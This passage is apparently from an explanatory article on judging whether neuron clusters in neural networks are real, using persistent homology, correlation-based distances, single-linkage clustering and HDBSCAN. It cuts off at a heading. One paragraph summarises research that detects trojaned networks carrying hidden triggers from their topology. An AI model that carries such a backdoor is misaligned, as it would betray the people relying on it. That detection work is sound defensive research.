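# Topological Persistence and Stability as Tests of Neuron Clusters in Neural Networks

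## Neuron clusters, persistent homology and five senses of robust

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, called neurons, that learns its settings from training examples. To understand how a trained network works, researchers often look for groups of neurons that behave alike. Topological persistence and stability analysis are ways to test these groups. Persistence measures how long a group holds together as the analyst loosens the standard for calling two neurons alike. Stability analysis measures what happens to the group when the data, the settings or the training run change.

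Suppose an analyst runs a few thousand images through a network and notices that thirty neurons tend to fire on the same ones. She has to decide whether this group is a real part of the network or a product of those particular images, the formula she used to measure similarity, or the cutoff at which she counted two neurons as similar.

### Neurons, activations and learned features

A network arranges its neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Given a list of numbers x, a layer multiplies x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is therefore φ(Wx + b). *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), gives this definition. Training adjusts W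 and b until the last layer's answers on the examples are mostly right.

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for one input. Its activation profile consists of its activations over a set of inputs, and the neuron "fires" on an input when its activation there is clearly above zero. Recording activations requires no change to the network. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a tool for visualising the shape of activations, uses a small piece of code attached to a layer to copy the layer's output as each batch of inputs passes through.

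A neuron's activation measures how strongly it responded. An attribution is a score for how much an input part, a neuron or a feature contributed to a given output. Some attribution methods compute how much the output would change if the input changed slightly; others cover part of an image and measure how the output changes. A neuron can have a high activation but an attribution near zero if the later layers give it almost no weight.

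Single neurons are also awkward units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one concept often involves many neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has an activation on each input, so an analyst can group features in the same way as neurons. Here, a neuron cluster is a group of neurons or of learned features that lie close together under a stated distance.

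Grouping neurons is useful because a layer may hold thousands of units, too many to inspect one at a time, and neurons that share a job can be named, monitored or removed together. Sometimes the aim is only to make a diagram easier to read. *FlowGenesis* (2026), which describes a method for growing and pruning a network's neurons during training, sets the distance between two neurons at 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their responses, and sorts the neurons into at most five clusters. It then displays the correlations on held-out inputs with the neurons in the same order. The network trained on news articles shows a large block of neurons with very similar responses. These clusters are adequate for colouring a diagram, but they would be weak evidence that the network has five parts, since a procedure with a limit of five will usually return a few groups from any data.

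The cutoff can affect the result even more than that. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines 384 SAE features from one block of a driving network, across 106,360 recorded scenes. The study drops 125 features that fire on fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one that fires on more than half, which leaves 258. It records whether each feature fires in each scene, links two features when the correlation between their records reaches a cutoff, and counts each connected set of three or more features as a cluster. At a cutoff of 0.20, 238 of the 258 features form a single cluster.

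That cluster is clearly not one functional unit, and the study labels it a collapsed component. It results from chaining. If feature A correlates with B, and B with C, all three end up in one cluster even when A and C are unrelated. Raising the cutoff removes links and breaks up the cluster, but each cutoff can give a different list of clusters, and the data do not determine which cutoff to use.

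### Persistent homology from the beginning

Persistent homology deals with this by trying every cutoff and keeping a record of what appears and disappears on the way.

Persistent homology starts from a point cloud, a finite set of points with distances between them. To study neuron clusters, the analyst makes each neuron a point and puts neurons with similar profiles close together. Much published work instead makes each *input* a point. Athreya and Rosen, for example, take 200 test images and place each one according to the activations it causes in a layer, so their clusters are clusters of images and show how well the network keeps its classes apart. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a tight cluster of images is not evidence for a tight cluster of neurons.

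As a distance threshold grows from zero, two points join once the threshold reaches the distance between them. (With correlation, where higher values mean greater similarity, the cutoff falls instead.) For example, four points on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 10 are separate components at threshold 0. The points at 0 and 1 join at threshold 1, the point at 3 joins them at 2, and the point at 10 joins the rest at 7. A component's birth is the threshold at which it appears, its death is the threshold at which it merges into another, and its persistence is the difference between the two. In this example, all four components are born at 0, three die at 1, 2 and 7, and one never dies.

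A barcode shows each of these lifespans as a horizontal bar. A persistence diagram shows each lifespan as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. The part of the theory that counts connected components is called H0.

A bar and a cluster are easy to confuse. The three left-hand points become a single cluster at threshold 2, and this cluster merges with the fourth point at threshold 7. Its lifetime, the range of thresholds over which it exists, is therefore 5, but no bar in the barcode has that length.

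The method can record loops as well as components, but this requires a rule for when a ring of points counts as hollow and when it counts as filled in. The usual rule is the Vietoris-Rips complex, which at a given threshold contains every set of points whose pairwise distances are all within the threshold. Two such points give an edge, three give a filled triangle, four a solid tetrahedron, and so on. For example, if the points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the four sides appear at threshold 1 and form a loop. At about 1.41 the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. H1 is the part of homology that counts loops, and this loop has a bar from 1 to 1.41. The sequence of complexes, which grows as the threshold rises, is called a filtration.

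In *Barcodes*, a survey for mathematicians, Ghrist uses a ring-shaped cloud of points to explain why a single threshold is not enough. At small thresholds, the ring has many small, accidental holes. A threshold large enough to close them also closes the large hole in the middle, which is the feature of interest. Ghrist concludes that it is a mistake to look for the best threshold, and that we should instead examine which holes persist as the threshold increases.

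### Why long bars came to mean signal

The method in its present form comes from *Topological Persistence and Simplification* (Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian, 2002), which followed a conference version in 2000. Parts of it existed earlier. Patrizio Frosini's size functions, from the early 1990s, already contained the information now in H0, and Sergey Barannikov described the pairing of births with deaths in 1994. The 2002 paper added a fast algorithm for points in three dimensions and used the method to sort the topological changes in a filtration into features and noise by how long they last.

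Its main demonstration was gramicidin A, a small protein that forms a channel through which water and ions cross cell membranes. The paper represented the molecule by 318 points and built it up in 8,591 steps, adding one point, edge, triangle or tetrahedron at a time. (It used alpha complexes, which exploit the geometry of the surrounding space, rather than Vietoris-Rips complexes.) Many tunnels open and close along the way. Discarding every tunnel that lasted fewer than 2,688 steps left the known channel. The paper already included plans to use persistence for clustering in very large datasets, such as the positions of galaxies.

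Ghrist states the general rule that lasting features are signal and brief ones are noise, and Athreya and Rosen apply it to activations. The reasoning is sensible. An uneven sample leaves small gaps and rings between neighbouring points, which close when the threshold rises slightly. Structure on a scale well above the spacing of the points persists until the threshold is much larger.

Biologists already knew about the channel in gramicidin A, so the result could be checked against it, but a group of neurons usually has no known answer to check against. The method also does not produce the figure of 2,688. Persistent homology removes the need to choose a distance threshold, but anyone who wants a yes or no must then choose how long a bar must be to count. A real structure can also have a short bar simply because it is small.

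Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, connected a bar's length to the stability of the feature it represents. They argued that the importance and the stability of a feature are "overlapping, if not identical concepts", because importance can be measured by how much change it takes to remove the feature. They supported this with a theorem that limits how far a small change in the input can move the bars. The argument is good for the functions in that theorem, but "robust" has come to mean much more when applied to neurons, so it helps to separate the meanings.

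### Five things "robust" can mean

An analyst who calls a neuron cluster robust may be making any of these claims:

1. **It lasts over many thresholds.** She compares the threshold at which the group is complete with the one at which it merges with others. This is persistence, and it needs nothing beyond a single table of distances.
2. **It changes little when the data change little.** She drops a few inputs or adds a little noise to the activations, and computes the cluster again. This is stability in the narrow sense, and it is the claim on which the stability theorems bear.
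3. **It exceeds what chance produces.** Any large table of numbers contains some tight groups. She therefore needs a null model: artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data and lack the structure she is testing for.
4. **It returns.** The same group, or a recognisable counterpart, turns up with a fresh set of inputs, with other reasonable settings, or in a network trained again from a different seed, the random starting point of a training run. In a retrained network even the comparison takes work, since neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other.
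5. **Removing it changes what the network does.** She sets the group's activations to zero and looks at the outputs, a procedure that goes by the name of ablation.

No claim on this list implies the next. For example, ten neurons in a layer might respond to 1,000 photographs with unrelated random noise, except on one corrupted photograph, where all ten activations jump to a hundred times their usual fluctuation. That photograph alone raises the correlation between any two of them to about 0.91. Under the distance 1 − ρ, the ten neurons are then about 0.09 from each other and roughly 1 from the other neurons, so they form a separate cluster at thresholds from about 0.09 to roughly 1. This cluster is persistent but not stable, because deleting the photograph drops the correlations to around zero.

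Suppose instead that the ten neurons respond to bright photographs. There are hundreds of these, so deleting one makes no difference. But if most of the layer responds to brightness, artificial data that preserve each neuron's response to brightness and scramble everything else will contain groups just as tight, so the cluster is no tighter than chance would produce. Now suppose the ten neurons respond to a watermark that one picture agency prints on its photographs. The scrambled data contain no group as tight, but the cluster disappears when the analyst uses pictures from other sources. Finally, suppose the watermark is common, so the cluster reappears in every new set of photographs and every retrained network. Zeroing the ten neurons may still not change any of the network's answers, because later layers don't use them.

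The stability theorem covers small changes in the distances between neurons, so the corrupted photograph isn't a counterexample to it. Deleting one photograph in a thousand is a small change to the dataset, but it moved the distances between the ten neurons from 0.09 to about 1, which is nearly as far apart as unrelated neurons can be. Importance can therefore be equated with stability only for changes that are small in terms of these distances. Whether dropping an input or retraining a network is such a change depends on how the analyst turned activations into distances.

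The five claims also have no fixed order in which a cluster must satisfy them. Ten neurons may do an indispensable job together and still have almost no lifetime as a cluster, because one neuron outside the group correlates with them and with everything else, and connects them to the rest of the layer as soon as they come together. Ablation would show that the group is important, but a barcode would not.

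## Turning activations and attributions into distances between neurons

Every distance between neurons starts from a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Each cell holds the neuron's activation on that input, so a column is a neuron's activation profile. In a language model, a row usually stands for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an image network, a convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. The analyst has to reduce each grid to one number to fit it in a cell. He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, suggest using the grid's mean, maximum or norm, which measures its overall magnitude. These numbers can differ widely. For example, a filter that responds strongly to one small bird in the corner has a high maximum but a low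 mean.

### Columns as points, rows as points

If each column is a point, the points form a cloud of neurons, and two neurons are close when they respond similarly across the inputs. If each row is a point, the points form a cloud of inputs, and two inputs are close when they cause similar activations across the layer. The survey by Ballester and colleagues covers studies of both kinds.

Zheng and colleagues (2021) used columns to compare 70 networks trained on clean images of handwritten digits with 70 that carried a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave. The neurons of the trojaned networks joined up at smaller distances on average, and some of their loops contained links between early and late layers, which the clean networks lacked. Naitzat and colleagues (2020) used rows and found that the cloud of inputs from one class loses components and holes as it passes through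 the layers. Wheeler and colleagues (2021) found that the complexity rises at some layers instead. These two results concern how a network rearranges its inputs, so resolving their disagreement wouldn't identify any groups of neurons.

A set of inputs can have the same distances and barcode whether two neurons are strongly correlated or uncorrelated. Suppose four inputs produce the activations (5, 4), (4, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in a layer of two neurons. These points are the corners of a rectangle with sides of about 1.41 and 4.24, and the correlation between the neurons is 0.8. Now move the rectangle so that its sides line up with the axes and the same inputs produce (4.24, 1.41), (4.24, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1.41). The distances between inputs, and therefore the bars in their barcode, are unchanged, but the correlation between the neurons is now 0.

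Comparing columns also loses information, because the distance between two neurons doesn't show which inputs they agree on. An analyst who finds a cluster has to go back to the table to learn what it responds to.

### Distances between activation profiles

Take two neurons with profiles x and y, whose activations on input i are xᵢ and yᵢ. The Euclidean distance is √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², with the sum running over all inputs. The cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two profiles and

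cos θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²).

The Pearson correlation ρ uses the same formula after subtracting each neuron's average activation from its profile. Many studies of neurons, including *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022), use 1 − |ρ| as the distance.

The three measures differ in how they respond to scaling a profile or adding a constant to it. For example, the Euclidean distance from the profile (1, 2, 3) is 3.7 to (2, 4, 6) and 17.3 to (11, 12, 13). The corresponding cosine distances are 0 and 0.05, because scaling a profile doesn't change its angle but adding a constant does. All the correlations are 1, so the distance 1 − |ρ| between any two of the three neurons is 0.

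Correlation is unaffected by a neuron's scale, which is useful in networks that replace negative activations with zero. In these networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's outputs. The neuron's activations become ten times as large, which changes its Euclidean distances to other neurons but not its correlations with them. Cosine distance is also unaffected by the rescaling, but it is near 0 for any two neurons whose activations fluctuate slightly around a high value, even if the fluctuations are unrelated.

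One minus the absolute correlation does not always obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. Suppose that, after subtracting the averages, neuron U has the profile (1, −1, 0, 0), neuron V has (0, 0, 1, −1), and neuron W has their sum, (1, −1, 1, −1). U and V are at 90 degrees, so the distance between them is 1. W is at 45 degrees to both, and the cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, so its distance from each is about 0.29. The route from U to V through W is therefore about 0.59 long, shorter than the direct route. *On triangle inequalities of correlation-based distances for gene expression profiles* (Chen, Ng and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which (6, 4, 9), (6, 9, 5) and (3, 10, 7) have pairwise distances of 0.077, 0.339 and 0.679.

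The square root of 1 − ρ² avoids the problem. It equals the sine of the angle, so W is now 0.71 from each of the others, and the detour is 1.41 against a direct distance of 1. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, prove that it obeys the triangle inequality for any three profiles. They also explain that one minus the cosine fails because, for small angles, it grows roughly with the square of the angle, so two small steps add up to less than one step of twice the size. The sine grows more slowly as the angle increases, so doubling an angle at most doubles its sine.

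| Distance | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ρ | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 | can fail |
| 1 − \|ρ\| | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | can fail |
| √(1 − \|ρ\|) | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 | holds |
| √(1 − ρ²) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | holds |
| √((1 − ρ)/2) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1 | holds |

This matters little for H0. A Vietoris-Rips complex needs only one number for each pair of points. The three formulas with absolute or squared correlations all rise as |ρ| falls, so neurons join in the same order and form the same groups under each formula.

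The choice of distance formula changes how long the groups last. Suppose group A is complete once the cutoff on |ρ| has fallen to 0.95, and merges with other neurons at 0.80. Group B is complete at 0.40 and merges at 0.20. Under 1 − |ρ|, group B has the longer lifetime, 0.20 against 0.15. Under √(1 − ρ²), group A has the longer lifetime, 0.29 against 0.06. A ranking of clusters by persistence therefore depends partly on the formula, and the activations don't determine which formula is right.

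Chen and colleagues recommend √(1 − |ρ|), partly because it gave more repeatable clusters than 1 − |ρ| when they resampled 35 sets of cancer gene-expression data. But their clustering methods add or average distances, so the sizes of the distances affect which clusters form. Connected components depend only on the order of the distances, which the square root preserves, so it can't make them more repeatable in this way.

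### The functional connectome

In neuroscience, a functional connectome is a map of which brain regions are active together. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) apply the idea to artificial networks in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*. They run held-out inputs through a trained network and record the activations of every hidden neuron in every layer. The network's functional connectome is a square matrix of the absolute correlation |ρ| between each pair of neurons, with zeros on the diagonal. These entries measure similarity, so the distance between two neurons is 1 minus their entry. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons has about 50 million pairs, but a spanning tree, which has one fewer link than there are neurons, is enough to find the components.

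Songdechakraiwut and Wu note that there is no accepted standard for whether to keep the sign of a correlation, and they drop it because they are interested in the strength of a link. A decent argument for dropping it is that if two neurons in a layer have a correlation of exactly −1, each one's output is a straight-line function of the other's, so one of them is redundant to the next layer on those inputs. *Decorrelating neurons using persistence* (2023), which describes a way to reduce the highest correlations during training, also treats neurons as similar whenever their absolute correlation is large.

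Taking the absolute value of the correlation puts neurons with opposite behaviour in the same cluster. A neuron that fires on bright images can be almost no distance from one that fires on dark images. Both could fairly be called "brightness neurons", but they don't fire together, and switching both off may remove effects that cancel out. If the sign matters, √((1 − ρ)/2) keeps it and puts such neurons as far apart as possible.

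With three or more neurons, taking the absolute value of correlations can hide differences between networks that reversing the signs of neurons cannot remove. Suppose every pair among three neurons has a correlation of +0.5, so all three tend to rise together. In another network, every pair has a correlation of −0.5, which forces the three standardised activations to sum to zero on every input. Both networks have the same functional connectome, but reversing the sign of one neuron changes the signs of two of the three correlations, so no series of reversals can change all three.

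Pearson correlation also detects only linear relations. A neuron that fires on both very bright and very dark images depends entirely on brightness, yet it can have zero correlation with a neuron that tracks brightness. Mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, would detect the link but is harder to estimate. Spearman correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks, is less sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example, one corrupted photograph among a thousand raised the Pearson correlation between unrelated neurons to about 0.91. The same photograph would raise their Spearman correlation by about 0.003, because even an extreme value can only take the top rank.

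### Graphs built from weights

A correlation between neurons in different layers doesn't tell us whether one influences the other. Some constructions therefore use the network's weights.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, build a separate graph for each input. The nodes are all the neurons, including the input and output units, and the edges connect neighbouring layers. The edge from neuron u to neuron v has strength |w·h|, where h is the activation of u and w is the network's weight from u to v. An activation of 10 with a weight of 0.01 therefore gives a weaker edge (0.1) than an activation of 0.5 with a weight of 4 (2). They add the edges from strongest to weakest, and H0 records how the connected components merge.

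To check whether these pieces carry information about the task, Gebhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an image's class from the pieces alone. On handwritten digits, the classifier was right 89.3% of the time for one network, whose own accuracy was 97.6%, and 89.1% of the time for another, whose own accuracy was 88.8%. On adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer, the classifier recovered the true class 70.3% of the time for the first network and 83.4% for the second.

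So the pieces contain much of what the network uses, but they are routes through the network rather than neuron clusters. Two neurons in the same layer never share an edge in this graph, however similar they are, and can join the same piece only through a neuron in a neighbouring layer. The graph also changes with every input, so a group that appears for one photograph may not appear for the next.

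Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, use only weights, not activations. They set negative weights to zero and divide each remaining weight into a neuron by the sum of all the positive weights into that neuron. This gives the relevance of one neuron to the next, a number between 0 and 1. For neurons further apart, they multiply the relevances along each path and keep the largest product. For example, if the relevances along the path with the largest product are 0.5 and 0.4, the relevance between its two ends is 0.2. As the relevance threshold falls from 1 towards 0, a set of neurons enters the filtration once every pair in it has at least the threshold relevance.

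This gives one filtration for the whole network, with no inputs to choose. However, it ignores inhibition, and neurons in the same layer again have no direct link, since no path runs between them. It is also sensitive to the rescaling described above. Suppose two neurons feed a third with weights of 1 each, so both have a relevance of 0.5. If we multiply one neuron's activations by nine and divide its outgoing weight by nine, its relevance drops to 0.1 and the other's rises to 0.9, even though the network computes exactly what it did before. Gebhart and colleagues' graph changes too. The edges out of the rescaled neuron keep their weights, because the changes to its activation and outgoing weight cancel, but the edges into it become nine times as strong.

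### Replacing activations with attributions

A simpler way to include a neuron's contribution is to fill each cell of the table with the neuron's attribution score on that input, then compare columns as before. Neurons are then close when they contribute to an output on the same inputs. The analyst also has to choose which output to use, because two neurons in an image classifier may have similar attributions for the "cat" score but unrelated ones for the "dog" score.

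A common attribution score is (a − b)·g, where a is the neuron's activation, g is the rate at which the output changes with a, and b is a baseline activation that represents the neuron's absence, usually zero or the neuron's average. If the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, g is the same for every input, so neither the choice of baseline nor the switch from activations to attributions affects |ρ|. In a deep network, g varies between inputs, and both choices can change |ρ| substantially.

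For example, neuron P has activations (2, 2, 4, 4) on four inputs and neuron Q has (2, 4, 2, 4). Their correlation is 0, so their distance under 1 − |ρ| is 1, the maximum. Suppose later layers pass both neurons on to the output only for the second and third inputs, so that g is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. With a baseline of zero, the attribution profiles are (0, 2, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 2, 0), and the distance is 0.36. With each neuron's average as the baseline, the profiles are (0, −1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), which have a correlation of −1, so the distance is 0. The distance therefore depends on whether we use activations or attributions and on which baseline we choose, and neither choice involves persistence.

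Attributions reflect a neuron's effect on the output more closely than activations do, but clusters of attribution profiles depend on all the assumptions of the attribution method. GALE, a tool for comparing explanation methods, also uses attribution scores, but its points are inputs rather than neurons.

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, go in the opposite direction and use persistence to compute an attribution. Their problem is to find which entries in a computer log influenced a language model's written answer. Each token of the answer is a point, placed by its internal activations in one layer, and the distance between two tokens is the largest difference in any single coordinate. They compute the H0 diagram with the whole log in the prompt, remove some entries, and compute it again with the answer held fixed. The score is

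TAD = Σ W₁(Dₗ, D′ₗ),

summed over the layers l. Here Dₗ and D′ₗ are the diagrams before and after the removal, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the total shift needed to match one diagram to the other. Entries whose removal causes a large shift get a high score.

The test used 587 log entries from an attack staged on a practice network in October 2025. Only 20 of the entries belonged to the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answers in three styles: one that copied words from the log, one that kept a few keywords, and one that shared almost no words with it. Averaged over four language models, the share of TAD's flagged entries that were correct was 94% for the first style, 87% for the second and 58% for the third.

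Fayyazi and colleagues also report an average accuracy of over 97%, but calling every entry harmless would score 96.6%. We can calculate how many attacks TAD caught from their figures for accuracy and F1 (a score that combines missed entries and false alarms). With Qwen3-4B and copied words, TAD found 11 of the 20 attack entries and raised no false alarms. With Gemma-3-4B and almost no shared words, it found 3 and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones.

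TAD measures influence on the arrangement of tokens, so it belongs with the row-as-point methods and doesn't identify groups of neurons. A single coordinate with an unusually wide range can also dominate its distance between two tokens. But the paper's opening example shows why attribution in general needs caution. Given five log entries and one answer, cosine similarity picked entry 4, a word-overlap score picked entry 2, an earlier token-level method picked entry 3, and TAD picked entry 5, which was correct. The example was presumably chosen to make TAD look good, but the other three methods also disagreed with one another.

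### Silent neurons and the choice of inputs

A neuron with the same activation on every input has zero variance, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* discards such neurons, reasoning that a constant output only acts as a fixed offset for later layers. That is reasonable for the inputs used, but a neuron that is constant on photographs of animals may vary on photographs of text. Neurons that rarely fire are a bigger problem, because two neurons that each fire only once, on the same image, have a correlation of 1. Analysts therefore often set a minimum firing rate.

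Whether neurons cluster together can depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose one neuron detects wheels and another detects windscreens. Each fires on 80% of car photographs, independently of the other, and never on anything else. The correlation between them is 0.67 if half the photographs show cars, and 0 if all of them do. Both values are correct, because the neurons both respond to cars, which correlates them in the mixed set, but they respond to different parts, so the correlation disappears when every photograph shows a car.

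Using few inputs will also make some unrelated neurons appear close. For 1,000 neurons with independent, normally distributed activations, the largest of the half-million correlations would be somewhat above 0.5 with 64 inputs and about 0.15 with 1,024. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes that the length of the data typically limits how many nodes a correlation network can have.

Barbara and colleagues (2024), whose work Ballester and colleagues review, object that the dataset has too much influence on activations. They score each neuron by the size of the weights that lead from it towards the output, and use the differences between scores as distances. In small networks, the average persistence from these scores predicted the gap between training and test accuracy slightly better than the average persistence from correlations. But a single score per neuron is not enough for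 finding clusters, because two neurons with equal scores have a distance of zero even if they respond to completely different things.

### Neurons that carry several features

Neuron W in the triangle example had a profile equal to the sum of two unrelated ones. A neuron can have such a profile if it responds to two unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets. It is then 0.29 from both a pure cat-face neuron and a pure car-bonnet neuron, so all three form one component at a threshold of 0.29. A single such neuron can chain two unrelated clusters together. Switching to another of the correlation formulas doesn't prevent this, because they all join neurons in the same order.

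This is a strong reason to cluster SAE features instead. If the dictionary has learned one feature for cat faces and another for car bonnets, the bridge disappears. The table stays the same except that its columns hold feature activations. But the dictionary comes from a second training run, with its own size and seed, and it reproduces the original activations only approximately, so a cluster of features describes the network less directly than a cluster of neurons does.

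Features also fire rarely, so correlation can miss relationships between them. If two features each fire on 1% of inputs and never on the same one, their correlation is about −0.01, close to the zero expected for unrelated features. A feature for French text and a feature for German text may therefore look unrelated, although both identify a language. Analysts can also compare features by direction, since each feature adds a fixed pattern to the layer's activations when it fires. The cosine distance between two such patterns can be computed without any inputs, and it can be small even for features that never fire together.

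## How long a cluster lasts as the distance threshold grows

Once every pair of neurons has a distance, a short procedure produces the whole H0 barcode:

1. Put each neuron in a component of its own, and sort the pairs from the smallest distance to the largest.
2. Take the next pair. If its two neurons are in different components, merge the components and record the distance as a death.
3. If the two neurons are already in the same component, skip the pair.
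4. Stop when one component is left.

The procedure uses union-find, a standard data structure, to check quickly whether two neurons share a component. One neuron represents each component, and every other neuron has a pointer that leads to its representative, directly or through other neurons. Merging two components adds one pointer between their representatives. The checks are so fast that sorting the pairs takes most of the running time.

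### An example with six neurons

Suppose neurons A to F have the distances below, and the eight pairs not listed are all 0.70 apart.

| Distance | Pair | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A–B | merge, death at 0.10 |
| 0.12 | D–E | merge, death at 0.12 |
| 0.15 | B–C | merge, death at 0.15; ABC is complete |
| 0.18 | A–C | skip |
| 0.20 | E–F | merge, death at 0.20; DEF is complete |
| 0.22 | D–F | skip |
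| 0.60 | C–D | merge, death at 0.60; one component is left |

The five pairs that caused merges connect all six neurons without forming a loop, so they make up a spanning tree. This tree has the smallest total length of any spanning tree (1.17 here), which makes it the minimum spanning tree. Each merge uses the shortest link between a component and the neurons outside it, because the procedure has already processed every shorter pair. Any spanning tree without this link must connect the component to the other neurons through another link at least as long, and replacing that link with the shortest one never makes the tree longer. The deaths in the barcode are therefore the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree.

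A minimum spanning tree is enough to find the components at any distance threshold, because cutting every tree edge longer than the threshold leaves exactly those components.

The procedure is also the same as single-linkage clustering, which is decades older than persistent homology. *Proximity Alert* (2026) explains that hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the smallest distance between a point in one and a point in the other, while complete linkage uses the largest. Athreya and Rosen accept that H0 and the single-linkage merge tree hold essentially the same information. An analyst who switches from single linkage to H0 won't find any new clusters, but will gain the habit of measuring how long clusters last and theorems about how far the bars can move.

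### The length of a bar and the lifetime of a cluster

The group ABC forms at threshold 0.15 and merges with DEF at 0.60, so its lifetime is 0.45. The bar that ends at this merge is longer, at 0.60, because every bar starts at threshold 0, when each neuron is alone.

The bar measures separation, because no link crosses the gap until the threshold reaches 0.60. The lifetime also takes into account how tight the group is. If A, B and C were 0.50 from one another, the bar would still have length 0.60, but the group would exist only from 0.50 to 0.60. Counting the bars that extend past a given threshold gives the number of components at that threshold, but the lifetime is needed to judge whether A, B and C form a group in their own right.

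The barcode also doesn't show which neurons belong together. Suppose five neurons form a chain with links of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, and a sixth neuron is 0.60 from the nearest of them. The barcode is the same as before, but the long bar now comes from one isolated neuron instead of two groups of three. To study neuron clusters, the analyst has to keep the merge tree along with the bars.

*Stable and consistent density-based clustering via multiparameter persistence* (Rolle and Scoccola, 2020) defines persistent clusters separately from the bars of a persistence diagram. A "persistent cluster" has members as well as a birth and a death, and it ends when it merges with another cluster. The persistence diagram follows the elder rule, under which the component that appeared first survives a merge and the younger one dies. In the six-neuron example, all the components appear at 0, so the rule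 doesn't determine which one survives, and assigning the long bar to a particular neuron is arbitrary.

### How one neuron can join two groups

Adding a neuron G that is 0.25 from both C and D and 0.40 from the other four leaves the original fifteen distances unchanged, but the deaths become 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. The two groups now merge through G at 0.25, so the bar of length 0.60 is gone. The lifetime of ABC falls from 0.45 to 0.10, and that of DEF from 0.40 to 0.05.

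This effect is called chaining, and it also produced the cluster of 238 driving features described earlier. Chaining gets worse in larger layers because they have more neurons that could form a bridge. The route from C to D through G (0.50) can be shorter than the direct distance (0.60) because the distance 1 − |ρ| does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

The merge is correct in the sense that a path of similar neurons connects A to F. But the analyst wanted to know whether ABC is a unit, and the presence of a seventh neuron doesn't make the other six any more alike.

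Complete linkage resists chaining. It forms ABC at 0.18 and DEF at 0.22, adds G to one of them at 0.40, and joins everything at 0.70. G is equally far from both groups, so a tiny change in one distance would determine which one it joins. The usual fixes for chaining keep single linkage but make it harder for points in sparse regions to link clusters.

### HDBSCAN and excess of mass

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) changes the distances before it clusters. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) gives the definitions. A point's core distance is the distance to its minPts-th nearest neighbour, where minPts is a number the analyst chooses. The mutual reachability distance between points p and q is

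max{core(p), core(q), d(p, q)}.

A point in a sparse region has a large core distance, which increases its distance from other points. HDBSCAN then applies single linkage to these new distances.

If minPts is 2 and a neuron doesn't count as its own neighbour, G's core distance is 0.25, because it has two neighbours at that distance. ABC now forms at 0.18 and DEF at 0.22, but G still joins them at 0.25, so the new distances haven't helped.

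The next step does help. HDBSCAN works with λ = 1/distance, which rises with density, and follows the merge tree from the top down, so clusters appear by splitting off from larger ones. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) defines the stability of a cluster as the sum of the ranges of λ over which its points belong to it:

S(C) = Σ (λₚ − λ_birth).

Here λ_birth is the level at which the cluster splits off, and λₚ is the level at which point p leaves it. If we picture density as a landscape, the cluster's score is the volume of its hill above the level where it separates from its neighbours, which is why it is called "excess of mass".

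Without G, DEF splits off at a distance of 0.60 and breaks up at 0.22, so its stability is 3 × (1/0.22 − 1/0.60), or about 8.6. With G, it splits off at 0.25, so its stability is only 1.6. Adding G also lowers the stability of ABC from 11.7 to 4.7.

HDBSCAN then chooses among the clusters. According to *Automated Gadget Discovery in Science* (2022), if a cluster's children have a higher total stability than the cluster itself, their total replaces the parent's score, and the comparison continues up the tree. With a minimum cluster size of three, HDBSCAN returns ABC and DEF and labels G as noise, as most analysts would want.

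This result depends on a convention that HDBSCAN normally excludes the cluster containing every point from selection. If included, that cluster would score 7 × 4 = 28, against 6.3 for the two groups together, and would be selected instead. The result also depends on the minimum cluster size, since a minimum of four would remove both groups. Rolle and Scoccola show that pruning by size is unstable when a cluster stays close to the minimum size over a long range of thresholds.

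### ToMATo and the prominence of a peak

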